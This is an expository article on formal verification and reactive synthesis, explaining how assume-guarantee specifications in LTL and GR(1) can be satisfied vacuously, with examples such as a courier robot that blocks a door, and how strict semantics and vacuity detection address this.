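# Vacuous satisfaction and environment assumptions in formal specifications of reactive agents

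## What a conditional guarantee says and when it is empty

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and prove what programs do, a conditional guarantee is a specification of the form "if the environment satisfies A, the agent guarantees B". Many specifications for programs and robots that interact with their surroundings have this form. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and logicians call it vacuously true in that case. If the environment violates A, an agent can therefore provably satisfy its conditional guarantee without ever doing anything useful. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to do instead.

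### Agents, traces and temporal operators

The agents here are reactive systems, which Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, describe as systems whose main role is to maintain an interaction with their environment, rather than to compute a final result and stop. Their examples include operating systems and programs that control industrial plants. The environment is everything that determines the agent's inputs, including people, other machines and physical processes. A trace is one possible history of inputs and outputs. Theorists usually take traces to be infinite, and if a program stops, they repeat its last state forever so that the same mathematics applies.

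The running example is a courier robot that carries parcels along a corridor to an office behind a door, which other people open and close. At each time step, the robot reads an input, *open*, which is true or false, and sets an output, *deliver*, which is true when it hands over a parcel. Engineers state requirements on the resulting traces in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic.

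| Operator | Meaning at a given step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the following step | X open: the door is open one step from now |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later step | F deliver: the robot delivers a parcel sooner or later |
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬collide: the robot never hits anything |
| GF p ("infinitely often") | however late it gets, p will still hold again | GF deliver: there is no last delivery |

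F sets no deadline. A robot that makes its first delivery after a thousand years satisfies F deliver.

Safety properties, such as G ¬collide, rule out something bad, and liveness properties, such as GF deliver, require something good to happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined this distinction formally using finite prefixes of traces. If a trace violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For example, once the robot has hit someone, nothing that happens later makes G ¬collide true. For a liveness property, every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

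A specification without a liveness requirement is easy to satisfy by doing nothing. Manna and Pnueli give the classic example of an algorithm that shares a resource among several processes. The designer specifies that no two processes may use the resource at once but forgets to require that each interested process gets its turn. A program that never lets any process use the resource meets this specification.

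Engineers use formulas mainly for model checking and synthesis. In model checking, they already have an agent, or a model of one, and a tool searches all its traces for one that breaks the formula. The result is either a proof or a counterexample. In synthesis, the tool takes the formula and computes an agent that satisfies it whatever the environment does, or shows that no such agent exists. A formula is called realizable if such an agent exists. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) describes synthesis as an infinite game. In each round the environment sets its variables, then the agent sets its own, and the agent must win however the environment plays.

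Synthesis is much harder than model checking. For LTL, its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) describes a way around this in which a language model writes a circuit, a model checker looks for a counterexample, and the language model repairs the circuit. On 1,586 problems from the annual synthesis competition, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 with two rounds of this feedback, while the best dedicated tool solved 1,297. The model checker only checks the circuit against the formula, so if a useless agent satisfies the formula, the loop can produce a useless agent.

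### Three winning cells out of four

The courier's designer cannot simply demand GF deliver, because people may leave the door shut. So the designer writes

GF open → GF deliver

which means that if the door is open infinitely often, the robot delivers infinitely often. The left side is the assumption and the right side is the guarantee. The arrow is the plain implication of logic, equivalent to "not the assumption, or the guarantee".

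| Door opens infinitely often | Robot delivers infinitely often | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | satisfied |
| yes | no | violated |
| no | yes | satisfied |
| no | no | satisfied |

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, present this table as a payoff matrix. The payoff is 0 when the environment keeps the assumption and the agent breaks the guarantee, and 1 in the other three cells. These payoffs give a synthesis algorithm no basis for choosing among the three winning cells. A designer does have preferences among them, which the formula does not express. The robot is meant to deliver through an open door. Delivering despite a shut door (through a hatch, say) would be a bonus, and failing to deliver is tolerable only when the robot could not avoid it.

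### Three kinds of emptiness

Suppose first that an engineer checks the courier against a model of the building that mistakenly never lets the door go from shut to open. GF open is then false on every trace, so the obligation is never triggered and every robot passes, even one that cannot move because it has no battery. The engineer therefore learns nothing about the robot from the check.

This can also happen inside a single requirement. G(parcel → F deliver), "every parcel handed in is eventually delivered", holds on any trace where nobody hands in a parcel, because its trigger, the "if" part, never occurs. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning guided by temporal logic, gives the textbook version, in which the rule that every request is eventually granted holds on any trace without requests, whether or not a grant would have followed one. The extreme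 case is an assumption that no environment could meet. Aminof and colleagues point out that every agent strategy would then achieve every goal, so their definition of an environment assumption requires that at least one environment strategy can fulfil it.

The corrected model also includes the fact that the door swings out into the corridor and cannot open while the robot stands in front of it. The robot can therefore drive up to the door and stay there. The door never opens again, so the assumption GF open is false and the robot satisfies its specification against every possible environment. By contrast, a robot that breaks down halfway along the corridor violates the specification, because the door keeps opening but no parcels arrive.

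Synthesis tools do produce such agents. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) describe a maze of six cells shared by a robot and a moving obstacle. GR(1) is a class of conditional guarantees from which tools can compute controllers efficiently. The robot had to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often, on the assumption that the obstacle visits the other two corners infinitely often. Walls force both of them through the two middle cells, so they need to take turns, and the robot can reach its corners by waiting and passing. The tool slugs instead returned a strategy in which the robot drove into the lower left corner once the obstacle had moved to the upper part of the maze, and stayed there forever, blocking a corner that the obstacle had to keep visiting. If the obstacle was slow to start, the robot parked in the middle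 passage instead.

Bloem and colleagues draw an analogy to a football coach who promises the owners a win provided that none of the team's players gets injured, then injures one of them towards the end of the match.

In the remaining case, the robot works correctly. It waits beside the door, goes in whenever the door opens, and delivers infinitely often on every trace where the door opens infinitely often. The model contains many such traces, so the guarantee is not vacuous there. Then the owner moves the robot to the night shift, when the caretaker keeps the door locked. The proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees any deliveries. Inspecting the robot or the model would not reveal the problem, because the false assumption, that the door opens infinitely often, is about the building.

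If the robot worked day and night, a door that the caretaker locks every evening and opens every morning would satisfy GF open, which requires only that the door be open infinitely often. No finite stretch of time can violate a liveness property like this one. The robot would still have to make its deliveries, but the formula would not limit how long each one takes. A designer who wants prompt service has to assume more, for instance that the door opens within ten steps of a knock. That is a safety property, so a single unanswered knock on the first locked night would violate it permanently.

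An agent's behavior after an environment assumption is broken can matter a good deal. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. When a 101st plane arrives, a system synthesized from the plain implication may stop serving any plane at all, because the synthesis algorithm could treat the situation as already won.

We can separate some of these cases with a simple search for a trace of the robot in its model on which the door opens infinitely often. The search succeeds for the night-shift robot, but fails for the building with the modelling slip and for the robot that blocks the door. To tell those two apart, we also have to ask whether some other robot in the same building could have left the door free to open.

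### Where the form comes from and why engineers need it

The conditional form entered programming as a way to handle interference, which occurs when programs running at the same time change each other's data. *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (2016) traces the technique to work by C. B. Jones in 1981 and 1983. Jones's 1983 paper, *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, attached two clauses to each program's specification. A rely-condition records what changes to the shared data the programmer may expect from other programs, and a guarantee-condition limits the changes the program itself may make.

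In one of Jones's examples, several tasks search an array in parallel for the first entry with some property, and share a variable holding the lowest position found so far. Each task relies on the others never to raise that variable. In return, it guarantees that it will only lower the variable itself, and only to a position whose entry has the property. Each task's guarantee supplies what the others rely on, so programmers can develop the tasks separately. If a rely-condition is broken, Jones writes, "there is no specified constraint on the behavior of the program". Jones accepts this outcome, which is the left-hand column of Bloem's matrix. The method is still in development, and *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) adds to its algebra.

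Research on synthesis arrived at the same form in a different way. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recounts that around 1981 Wolper and Emerson each treated a specification as realizable if some trace or model satisfied it, which is acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, instead required the agent to satisfy the specification however the environment behaves. Later work adopted this version of the problem, which makes assumptions about the environment hard to do without.

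Pnueli's arbiter example shows why a specification may need an assumption about the environment. An arbiter hands out one resource to several clients. It must never grant the resource to two clients at once, and each client's request and grant must agree infinitely often, so that no client waits forever. No arbiter can guarantee this, because one client may take the resource and never release it, leaving nothing for the others. Pnueli repaired the specification with an implication: if every client that holds the resource eventually releases it, the arbiter serves every client. The repaired version is realizable, and a tool can compute the arbiter.

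The maze has the same structure. The robot's task is impossible against an arbitrary obstacle, which might sit in a middle cell forever, but becomes possible if we assume that the obstacle has errands of its own. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, report that first drafts of specifications are often unrealizable and that incomplete assumptions are a common reason. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) treats the need for some assumption as the general case. In robotics, the need arises for physical reasons. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, list a closed door, a failed camera and a low battery among the things that can stop a robot's software from doing its part and that the software cannot influence.

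A guarantee can be conditional even when it isn't written as an implication. In *Spectra*, Maoz and Ringert (2019) specified the controller of a Lego forklift that was meant to "always keep on delivering cargo". Because obstacles could block the forklift again and again, Maoz and Ringert weakened the requirement to say that, infinitely often, the forklift drops off its cargo, someone is pressing the emergency switch, or an obstacle is in the way. This is logically equivalent to saying that if there are no emergencies or obstacles from some point on, the forklift delivers infinitely often. On its own, a requirement like this also allows the forklift to stand in front of an obstacle forever.

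Engineers are therefore unlikely to give up conditional guarantees, and the dispute is over what, if anything, to add to them. One view holds that the plain implication is the right definition of correctness, and that a designer who dislikes the result should write better assumptions. A second view keeps the implication but has engineers check every passing result and distrust any that part of the requirement did not affect. A third would forbid the agent to make its own assumptions false, so that it could not satisfy the specification by standing in front of the door. A fourth gives the agent duties that still apply after an assumption fails, regardless of the cause.

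## The case for the plain implication: synthesis from GR(1) specifications

Under the plain implication, the agent fails in only one of the four outcomes in the courier's table, when the door keeps opening but the robot stops delivering. That makes blame easy to assign. If deliveries stop while the door keeps opening, the fault lies in the robot or the tool that built it. If the door stays shut, the fault lies with the building or with the designer who assumed the door would open. Even in their 2014 paper on the implication's failings, Bloem and colleagues write that the requirement is "very natural and captures the notion of correctness".

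The implication also lets teams work separately, as it did for Jones's array-searching tasks. One team proves that its component meets a guarantee P if the other component meets Q, the other team proves the converse, and neither has to read the other's code. Bloem and colleagues state that two components proved this way meet both guarantees when run together. This is right for safety guarantees if neither component may violate its guarantee until the other has already violated its own, because then there can be no first violation. It can fail for liveness guarantees. For example, a courier might promise to bring a parcel eventually if the clerk eventually signs for it, while the clerk promises to sign eventually if the courier eventually brings it. If each waits for the other, the parcel is never delivered, even though both implications are true.

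On this view, the designer is responsible for the assumptions. A synthesis tool works only from the formula, so it cannot check whether a door that the designer assumes will open actually will.

The view gained much of its practical standing from GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1). Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar published a synthesis algorithm for this class of specifications in 2006. Researchers used it to synthesize small but realistic industrial hardware from temporal logic for the first time.

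### The parts of a GR(1) specification

*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines the GR(1) class in full. The environment and the agent each have an initial condition, a safety condition that limits how their variables can change from one step to the next, and a list of liveness conditions, each of which must hold infinitely often. The courier fits this pattern if we add an output that is true while the robot stands directly in front of the door.

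| Part | Assumed of the environment | Guaranteed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | θₑ: the door is shut | θₛ: the robot is away from the door and is not delivering |
| Safety | ρₑ: a shut door stays shut at the next step if the robot is in front of it | ρₛ: the robot delivers only through an open door |
| Liveness | A₁: the door is open | B₁: the robot delivers |

With m liveness assumptions and n liveness guarantees, the plain implication reads

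(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF A₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Aₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF B₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Bₙ)

A designer can express "every request is eventually granted" in GR(1) by adding a variable that records whether a request is waiting, and requiring that infinitely often none is. Any requirement fits if a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize it. This is a machine that reads the trace step by step, with only one possible move each time, and accepts if it passes through a marked state infinitely often. Designers used to build these automata by hand, which is slow and invites mistakes, until *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (Morgenstern and Schneider, 2011) automated the translation for a large part of LTL. But no deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes "from some point on, the robot stays parked", so a designer cannot list that among the guarantees.

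### The game between agent and environment

In the synthesis game for such a specification, the environment may choose only inputs that ρₑ permits. The agent sees these inputs and may then choose only outputs that ρₛ permits. The initial conditions constrain the first round. The agent wins an infinite play if it meets every liveness guarantee infinitely often or if some liveness assumption holds only finitely often.

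The agent also wins if the environment runs out of permitted inputs. Suppose the courier robot's designer adds a second safety assumption, that the door opens one step after a knock. The robot can now stand in front of the shut door and knock. The new assumption requires the door to open, but the first requires it to stay shut, so the environment has no permitted input and the robot wins.

The algorithm finds the states from which the agent can win by repeatedly applying one operation, which Pnueli calls the controlled predecessor. For a set of states S, Cpre(S) contains every state from which the agent can force the play into S in one round, meaning that for every permitted input there is a permitted output that leads into S.

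Simple games need only one loop. To find the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, a solver starts with all the safe states and repeatedly discards those from which the agent cannot force the next state to be in the set, until the set stops changing. The result is a greatest fixed point, written ν, which is the largest set that the operation leaves unchanged. To find the states from which the agent can reach a goal, the solver starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds every state from which the agent can force the next state to be in the set, until there are none left to add. The result is a least fixed point, written μ. Visiting a goal infinitely often takes a loop of each kind, one inside the other, because the agent must reach the goal at a state from which it can reach the goal again.

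The algorithm has to handle several goals together. When Pnueli solved the arbiter game for the first client alone, the resulting strategy never granted the resource to the second client. The algorithm therefore makes the agent pursue the goals in rotation.

### Three nested fixed points

Assumptions add a third loop. For guarantee j, the set of winning states is

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (Bⱼ ∧ Cpre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Cpre(Y) ∨ (¬Aᵢ ∧ Cpre(X)) ]

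The large ∨ ranges over the liveness assumptions. The algorithm computes the sets Z₁ to Zₙ together as an outermost greatest fixed point, and the rotation returns to guarantee 1 after guarantee n. A state can qualify through any of the three terms in the bracket.

| Term | When a state qualifies |
|---|---|
| Bⱼ ∧ Cpre(Zⱼ₊₁) | Guarantee j is met now, and the agent can go on to pursue the next one |
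| Cpre(Y) | The agent can force the play closer to meeting guarantee j |
| ¬Aᵢ ∧ Cpre(X) | Assumption i is unmet now, and the agent can keep the play in such states unless it leaves through another term |

Without the ¬Aᵢ term, the formula would describe an agent that must meet its guarantees with no help from liveness assumptions. The term is needed because a courier beside a locked door should not lose the game for failing to deliver. But it places no condition on why the assumption is unmet, so it also lets empty wins into the algorithm. Bloem and colleagues explain in the 2011 paper that the term covers states from which the agent can force the play to stay forever where Aᵢ is false, "thus violating the left hand side of the implication".

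The courier's game is small enough to solve by hand. Z starts as the set of all states and Y as the empty set. On the first pass, the Bⱼ term adds every state in which the robot is delivering, and the ¬Aᵢ term adds every state in which the door is shut. The shut-door states are added because a robot in front of the door can keep it shut by staying there, and if the robot is elsewhere, either the door stays shut for another round or it opens and the robot delivers at once. On the next pass, Cpre(Y) adds the states in which the door is open and the robot is idle, because one round later either the door is still open and the robot can deliver, or the door is shut and the state is already in Y. Every state is now winning, so the computation stops.

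To extract a program, the tool keeps the intermediate sets and permits any move consistent with them. From a shut-door state, the robot may move to any other shut-door state, so it may wait beside the door or park in front of it. To produce a circuit, the tool must later choose one output for each situation, and it simplifies the logic as it does so. Whether the robot waits or parks can therefore depend on which behavior takes fewer gates.

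If we break the robot's arm so that it can never deliver, the set of winning states shrinks but still contains those in which the robot stands in front of a shut door. If the robot starts in one of those states, the tool would report that the specification is realizable.

### What the restriction to GR(1) buys

The algorithm needs on the order of n·m·N² symbolic steps, where N is the number of states and each step applies Cpre to a whole set. The 2006 paper gave a cubic bound, which Bloem and colleagues later corrected. N doubles with each Boolean variable, so the running time is exponential in the size of the specification. For unrestricted LTL the worst case is doubly exponential, and this lower bound is unconditional. The gap is large even for small inputs, since 4¹⁰ is about a million and 2 to the power 2¹⁰ has 309 digits.

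As a test, Bloem and colleagues synthesized the arbiter for a bus by the chip designer ARM. The bus connects up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, to memory and other devices. They assumed, among other things, that the device serving a transfer is ready infinitely often. Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 masters, about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. The circuit for 10 masters was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one.

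The arbiter nevertheless behaved sensibly, serving the masters in turn and working without problems alongside handwritten components. This supports the defenders, since an algorithm that permits empty wins need not produce one. But the good behavior depended on a fairness guarantee that the designers had added themselves. ARM's standard does not require the bus to be fair, and without the added guarantee an arbiter that never served any master would have been correct.

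### Strict semantics

The 2006 paper stated, without proof, that solving the game settles whether the plain implication is realizable. Klein and Pnueli (2010), in *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications*, showed that the game settles a stricter question. Because ρₛ is one of the rules of the game, the agent cannot break its own safety guarantee on purpose, even when that would make an assumption fail. The formula that the game really decides is

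(θₑ → θₛ) ∧ (θₑ → G(H ρₑ → ρₛ)) ∧ ((θₑ ∧ G ρₑ) → ((GF A₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Aₘ) → (GF B₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Bₙ)))

where H ρₑ means that ρₑ has held at every step so far. If the environment starts correctly, the agent must start correctly too. The agent must then keep its safety guarantee for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumption. Only the liveness parts are still joined by a plain implication.

Klein (2011), in *Topics in Formal Synthesis and Modeling*, works through an example by Roveri and colleagues that gives different results under the two readings. We can picture its input as a switch and its output as a lamp. The designer assumes that the switch stays off and that the switch and lamp agree infinitely often. The lamp must always match the switch and must also be lit infinitely often, which is impossible if the switch stays off. Under the plain implication, the agent can still satisfy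 the specification by keeping the lamp lit forever. If the switch stays off, the two never agree, so the second assumption is false. Under strict semantics, the agent must match the switch for as long as it stays off. The lamp then stays dark and the assumptions all hold, so the agent loses and the tool reports that the specification is unrealizable. Bloem and colleagues prefer this answer in the 2011 paper, because a user whose agent can succeed only by breaking its own safety rule would want to know.

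In another of their examples, which they credit to O. Maler, each side must raise a counter at every step, but the environment's counter stops at 10 and the agent's at 5. The environment is bound to fail eventually, so every agent satisfies the plain implication. Under strict semantics the specification is unrealizable, because the agent fails first. If the limits are swapped, the specification is realizable on both readings. Strict semantics is therefore better than the plain implication for assigning blame, since it takes account of which side broke the contract first.

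Any agent that satisfies the strict formula also satisfies the plain one. The 2006 method therefore never produced an incorrect agent, though it rejected some specifications that are realizable under the plain implication. Klein proves that the two readings agree whenever the environment is well-separated, meaning that no agent can force it to violate its assumptions. For users who want the plain reading in all cases, Klein adds two variables that record whether the agent has broken its initial or safety condition, and a liveness goal that requires both conditions to be unbroken. The agent may then break its safety condition only if it can make an assumption fail.

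### Two specifications for requests and grants

In two examples that differ by a single operator, Bloem and colleagues show how far strict semantics protects a designer. In both, r is a request from the environment and g is a grant by the agent. The first is

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The operator W is "weak until", so ¬r W g means that no request comes before a grant, and that no request ever comes if no grant does. The designer assumes that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before it is granted. Under these assumptions, the agent must grant every request at the next step.

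An agent that never grants anything satisfies the plain implication. The assumptions require the environment to keep making requests, but to wait for a grant before making another. Without grants, the environment must violate one of these assumptions, so the implication holds.

Under strict semantics, this agent loses because it is the first to break a safety condition. "Grant at the next step" is a safety guarantee, and the agent breaks it one step after the first request, when the environment has broken no safety assumption. If the environment stops sending requests, it could at most violate the assumption that requests keep coming, which is a liveness property and so cannot fail at any particular step.

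In the second specification, the agent must grant every request eventually:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → F g)

Now the agent that never grants also wins under strict semantics. It never breaks a safety guarantee, because it could always still give a grant later. The environment has the same choice as before, and an assumption fails whichever option it picks. If it stays silent, the play stays forever in states where r is false, and the agent wins through the ¬Aᵢ term of the fixed point.

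| Guarantee | Can an agent that never grants win under the plain implication? | Can it win under strict semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant at the next step | yes | no |
| Grant eventually | yes | yes |

Strict semantics therefore blocks an empty win only when the agent must break a safety guarantee to achieve it. The parked courier and the robot in the maze break none. Majumdar and colleagues would accept only non-conflicting strategies, which always leave the environment able to fulfil its liveness assumptions.

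A designer could try to turn every "eventually" into a deadline, which is a safety guarantee. This works for the request-grant agent, because the request has already arrived when the agent starts to stall, but it does not work for the courier. The robot cannot guarantee a delivery every ten steps, because the door may stay shut for longer than that. It can guarantee a delivery within ten steps of the door opening, but if it parks in front of the door, the door never opens and the deadline never takes effect.

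### Four goals and what a defender can reply

The main criticism of the plain implication is that correctness is only part of what people want from an agent. In the 2014 paper, Bloem and colleagues name four goals:

- **Be correct:** fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy:** fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when an assumption fails.
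- **Never give up:** if success cannot be enforced against every environment, try to succeed against those that allow it.
- **Cooperate:** where possible, let or help the environment fulfil the assumptions.

Laziness concerns guarantees that the agent could still enforce. Suppose an agent has to answer two kinds of request but can grant only one at a time, and the designer assumes that the two never arrive together. If they ever do, the plain implication lets the agent ignore every later request, even though it could drop one of the two and carry on as before. In the 2011 paper, Bloem and colleagues list this freedom to behave arbitrarily as a disadvantage of their algorithm. Giving up concerns goals that no agent can enforce. If success requires the agent to raise a signal and the environment to answer at the next step, again and again, no strategy is certain to work. The agent can still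 succeed if it keeps raising the signal, but not if it never raises it. A standard tool doesn't distinguish between these two strategies and reports only that the specification is unrealizable.

The critics express these differences as tables of payoffs. Only the order within each column matters, and numbers in different columns cannot be compared.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
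|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| kept | broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| broken | kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| broken | broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The error-resilient column rewards an agent for meeting its guarantee whatever the environment does. Robust synthesis replaces that all-or-nothing standard with degrees, so that a small breach by the environment excuses only a small breach by the agent. Neither change penalizes the parked courier more than a courier that fails because the caretaker has locked the door.

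The cooperative column is a bigger departure because it reverses the order of the two failures. A robot that blocks the door now ranks below one that breaks down in the corridor, because it has made the environment fail too. This ordering suits a system built from several components, where the environment of one component is the rest of the product. It fits less well when the agent's maker has signed a contract and the other side's failure doesn't concern the maker.

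A defender of the plain implication can answer that only the first goal is about correctness. The others are preferences, which the designer can write into the specification. If the courier must not block the door, the designer can add the safety guarantee "never stand in front of a shut door". The courier can then no longer keep the door shut, and the empty win disappears without any change to the algorithm. If a flight control system should go on serving planes after the 101st arrives, the designer can add a guarantee, under a weaker assumption, that states what service it must provide in that case.

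The alternatives also require more of the designer, who has to decide how much worse one failure is than another. Bloem and colleagues concede that defining such a measure is never easy. They compared eleven approaches, including the plain implication and strict semantics, and found none that met all four goals. They suspect that the best solution depends on the application, which is a reason to let someone who knows the application choose.

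This reply works only if designers notice what they have left out. When Bloem and colleagues specified the bus arbiter, they noticed mistakes immediately, because either the tool reported the specification unrealizable or the resulting system behaved nonsensically. Finding the cause was much harder. ARM's helpdesk spotted some errors by reading an early version of the formulas. Maoz and Ringert's specification for a Lego forklift did not prevent the robot from lifting cargo it had already lifted. They found this gap when the synthesized controller did so and destroyed the lifting mechanism, and they then added the missing guarantee.

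## The case for checking every pass: vacuity detection in model checking

A designer can add a missing requirement only after noticing that something is wrong, and model checkers give little help with that when a formula passes. If a check fails, the designer can step through the counterexample to find the fault, but after a pass the tool usually reports only that the formula holds.

Supporters of vacuity detection keep the plain implication but distrust a pass until a tool has shown that each part of the formula affected the result. In *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* (2004), Gurfinkel and Chechik recommended running this check with every model-checking run, and considered it essential before accepting a result that comes without a trace.

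### Unused triggers and the IBM figure

In a 1994 paper on verifying a microprocessor, Beatty and Bryant gave the name "antecedent failure" to the simplest case, in which a requirement passes because its trigger never occurs in the model.

Three years later, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These passes, they wrote, "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) quote these findings in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* as evidence that vacuity is a serious problem.

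The IBM report started a good deal of research, but its figure summarizes one laboratory's experience with hardware and describes first runs, when both the models and the formulas are still drafts. It doesn't measure how many vacuous passes remain at the end of a project, or how often they occur in software or robotics.

Beer and colleagues also extended the idea from triggers to any part of a formula. They define a formula as passing vacuously in a subformula if it would still pass in the same model whatever formula replaced that subformula. In a model without requests, "every request is eventually granted" passes, but so does "every request is eventually denied", so the part about grants doesn't affect the result.

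No tool can try every replacement, because there are infinitely many. Beer and colleagues identified a class of formulas for which one replacement is enough. For each formula in the class, their method replaces the smallest subformula that counts as interesting by true or false, then runs the model checker on the result, called the witness formula. If the witness formula also passes, the original pass was vacuous.

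If the witness formula fails, the model checker prints a counterexample to it as usual. That trace satisfies the original formula, so it shows the trigger occurring and the system meeting its obligation. Beer and colleagues called such a trace an interesting witness. Engineers can inspect it after a pass, and a trace that looks wrong may reveal a mistake even though the pass wasn't vacuous.

### Why true and false are enough

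Kupferman and Vardi extended the method in 1999 to a much larger class of formulas and to every subformula. Their argument relies on polarity. An occurrence of a subformula is positive if it lies under an even number of negations and negative otherwise. The left side of an implication counts as lying under a negation, because p → q means ¬p ∨ q.

If a subformula occurs positively, making it true at more steps can only make the whole formula easier to satisfy. The operators ∧, ∨, X, F and G preserve this direction, and each negation reverses it. The hardest replacement for a positive occurrence is therefore false. If the formula still passes with false in that position, it would pass with anything there. If it fails, the replacement changed the result, so the original pass was not vacuous in that subformula. For a negative occurrence, the hardest replacement is true.

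We can work through this by hand for G(request → F grant), which is the same as G(¬request ∨ F grant). F grant is positive, so we replace it with false and get G(¬request ∨ false), which simplifies to

G ¬request

This formula means that nobody ever makes a request. If the model checker confirms it, the original formula passed vacuously. Otherwise the model checker prints a trace that contains a request, and because the original formula passed, a grant must follow that request.

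The request has negative polarity, so we replace it with true. The result is G(true → F grant), or GF grant, which means that grants keep coming forever. If this passes, the requests made no difference to the original result. An arbiter that serves its clients in rotation, whether or not they ask, would pass. By the definition this is also a vacuous pass, although the arbiter may be working as its designer intended.

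Each subformula requires one extra model-checking run. A longer formula has more subformulas, and each run also takes more work, so in the worst case the total work grows with the square of the formula's length.

For the courier's specification, GF open → GF deliver, the right side is positive. Replacing it with false gives ¬GF open, which means that the door never opens from some point on. Checking this is the same search as before for a trace on which the door keeps opening, but a tool can now derive it automatically from the formula. It still catches the robot that parks in front of the door but not the false assumption about the night shift. It would also flag the robot in Majumdar and colleagues' maze and the agent that never grants anything, because neither leaves any trace on which all the assumptions hold.

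Vacuity detection needs only one witness to count a pass as non-vacuous, so it catches an agent that never does its job but can miss one that seldom does. Suppose the courier robot works properly if the door opens at the second step, and otherwise parks in front of it permanently. On every trace where the door is still shut at the second step, the robot satisfies its specification by blocking the door. But the model checker can find one trace with an open door and regular deliveries, so the pass counts as non-vacuous.

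### How many parts to test

The IBM method tests one subformula per formula. In 2002, Purandare and Somenzi argued in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that this misses too much. One of their examples was a floating-point multiplier that came with the model checker VIS. The multiplier needs three clock cycles for each operation, so its requirements naturally have the form "if p holds now, q holds three cycles later". When the IBM method replaces q with false, the resulting formula fails because p holds in the first cycle of a computation, so the method reports no problem.

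Purandare and Somenzi instead replaced each variable in the formula in turn. One requirement was that a multiplication starting with two valid inputs must produce a valid output, where "valid" excludes certain very small numbers that the multiplier does not handle. Of 24 replacements, 20 passed. When they looked into why, they found that the model of the environment never assigned a value to the start input, and that the highest bit of the exponent could be wrong after an overflow. They also found that the output was always valid, whatever the inputs, so they could drop the condition about starting with valid inputs and prove a stronger requirement.

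The thorough check found no bug in a circuit that tracks the smallest and largest numbers in a stream. On a reset, the circuit sets the minimum to the largest possible number and the maximum to zero. The check showed that the highest bit of each number is enough to identify a reset, which Purandare and Somenzi could use to strengthen the requirement.

They limited the extra computation by evaluating a formula and all its replaced versions together, working from the smallest subformulas upwards. Because of polarity, every state that satisfies the version with the harder replacement also satisfies the original, so the tool can use one set of states as a starting point when computing the other. If the harder version passes, the original must pass too, and the tool can skip checking the original. The worst case is still quadratic, but the overhead in practice was very small, and the combined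 check was occasionally faster than model checking alone.

Purandare and Somenzi also give an example in which the extra reports are useless. Several philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbors, and no two neighbors may hold the same chopstick at once. The model stores two bits for each philosopher, one for each hand, but the requirement is written in terms of the philosophers' states, such as "holding the right chopstick only" and "holding both". The thorough check reports vacuous passes because a shorter formula that mentions only the relevant bits would be enough. The two formulas are equivalent, so the engineer gains nothing by rewriting the requirement. Purandare and Somenzi accept such reports as noise and say that most of the vacuous passes they found led to better verification.

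The chopsticks illustrate a more general problem. *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) notes that vacuity has no universally accepted definition, and that under the existing definitions, rewriting a formula without changing its meaning can change the verdict. The formulas φ and φ ∨ (φ ∧ q), for example, are true on exactly the same traces, but whenever the longer one passes, it passes vacuously in q, because replacing q with false leaves φ. This fault lies in the specification alone, and *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* deals with formulas that every system satisfies vacuously. In other cases, an engineer has to work out whether a vacuity report reveals something about the system or only about the wording of the formula.

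### Replacing several parts together

Testing subformulas one at a time can also produce an ambiguous report. Suppose the courier must acknowledge every parcel with a light or a buzzer:

G(parcel → (light ∨ buzzer))

Replacing the light with false gives G(parcel → buzzer), and replacing the buzzer with false gives G(parcel → light). If both pass, the tool reports that neither signal matters. This may be because the robot always uses both signals, so either would be enough on its own, or because nobody ever hands in a parcel. To tell which, the tool has to replace both signals with false at once and check G ¬parcel.

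Gurfinkel and Chechik introduced the term mutual vacuity in 2004 for formulas that pass no matter how we replace a set of subformulas. A tool that looks for every such set can leave each atomic subformula alone, replace it with true, or replace it with false. Trying every combination takes up to 3ⁿ model-checking runs for a formula with n atomic subformulas, or 59,049 for a formula with ten.

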